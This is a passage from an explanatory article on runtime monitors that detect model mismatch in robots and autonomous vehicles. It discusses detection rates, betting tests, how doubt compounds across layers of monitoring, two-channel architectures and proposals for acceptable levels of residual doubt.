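They measured detection on the 210,221 runs in which a monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. Their general-purpose monitor missed 5.0% of these, an older method based on prediction scores missed 15.8%, and one that learned each transition separately missed 21.5%. These figures leave out the hardest runs, the roughly one tenth of those with a real mismatch in which even the monitor that knew the true probabilities raised no alarm.

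The general-purpose monitor was also weaker in the grids than the average suggests. A version that used the robot's position detected nearly twice as many mismatches there, so the general-purpose monitor must have missed about half. Engineers have to guess in advance what kind of error to look for, and a monitor that uses position may do no better than the general-purpose one if the real problem is battery wear.

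All the environments were simulations with a finite list of possible observations, and each mismatch was present from the first step, so the tests did not cover camera images or a system that changes halfway through a mission. If the engineers learned the set from data with a method that misses the truth 5% of the time, the probability of an alarm could be up to about 10% even if the system never changed.

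Widening the set makes it more likely to contain the truth but lowers the confidence computed from it. With a range of 0.55 to 0.95, the wind no longer violates the assumption, but the lowest probability that a robot makes three successful moves in a row falls from 0.65³ ≈ 0.27 to 0.55³ ≈ 0.17. The narrower set is more useful as long as it contains the truth, and the betting monitor gives engineers some chance of noticing when it does not.

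### Can the doubt ever stop?

The test of a set also relies on assumptions, for example that the robot's recorded positions are correct. A second monitor could check them, but it would need a model too. The taxiing aircraft already has several layers. Asaadi and colleagues compute confidence in the aircraft's position from a Bayesian network, which includes a detector for unfamiliar images and takes its probabilities from simulated data. Someone could doubt the detector, the simulator or both.

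Worst-case arithmetic shows that such a regress is tolerable if each layer carries much less doubt than the one it checks. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.999, the engineers are 95% confident in the model, and they are only 90% confident that this 95% is justified. The supported confidence is 0.999 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.85. If every further layer adds another 5% doubt, the confidence approaches zero. But if each doubt is a tenth of the one before (5%, 0.5%, 0.05% and so on), the confidence never falls below about 0.94.

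More data do not solve the problem if none of the candidate models is correct. Suppose engineers consider two models equally likely, one with a failure rate of 1% and one with 10%, but the true rate is 3%. After 1,000 runs with 30 failures, Bayes' rule makes the 1% model more than ten billion times as likely as the 10% model. The monitor then reports a confidence of 0.99 when the correct value is 0.97.

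A betting test could reveal this error. Suppose the set contains all failure rates from 0.5% to 1.5%, but the true rate is 3%. A monitor that doubles its stake after each failure and multiplies it by 0.984 after each success would typically reach 20 times its starting stake after about 600 runs. An alarm at that point would show that the set is wrong, but the engineers would still have to find a better one.

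Researchers have proposed several points at which to stop adding monitors. Jha and colleagues recommend simple, independent monitors for last-second protection, such as emergency braking, and for checking that the vehicle is in the conditions it was designed for. Engineers can verify these monitors by conventional methods, so they need no learned monitor above them. However, they still depend on sensors, and they can override a sensible plan, as the lane-keeping monitor did near the cyclist.

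Jha and colleagues propose checking the vehicle's model of the world by having it predict what each sensor should report next. A small error suggests that the model is still accurate, while a large one points to a sensor fault or a surprise such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. This tests the model against observations instead of another model. But if a sensor is wrong in the same way in every frame, its readings can perfectly match predictions based on its earlier ones. Jha and colleagues present the idea without an experiment, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

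A long operating record is another possible stopping point. After 1,000 failure-free runs, the 5% doubt in the earlier example adds only 0.00002 to the failure probability. But Bishop and colleagues point out that such figures assume that the tests represent real use and that the checking method detects every failure. More runs of the same kind cannot remove doubt about either condition, because unrepresentative tests or a checker that misses failures would produce the same failure-free record.

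*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a two-channel system whose structure simplifies the assessor's calculation. Such a system usually pairs a complex channel with one so simple that it may have no faults. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one has a fault. If the complex channel has a failure probability of 0.001 and the simple one has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the product is one in 100,000. But an assessor can multiply these numbers only if the doubts about the two channels are unrelated. If the teams that built the channels misunderstood the same requirement, the product is too low. For tasks such as recognising pedestrians, it may also be impossible to build a second channel that is simple enough.

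The last proposal is to agree on how much doubt is acceptable. British regulators require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". A study group on nuclear software discussed adding a similar rule for confidence, "as confident as reasonably practicable", but Bishop and colleagues reported in 2011 that nobody had adopted it. Such a rule would make assessors state their doubt, but it would depend on their judgement, and Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at estimating extreme probabilities. If assessors state 5% doubt when they should have stated 20%, the worst-case failure probability is 0.20 instead of 0.051.
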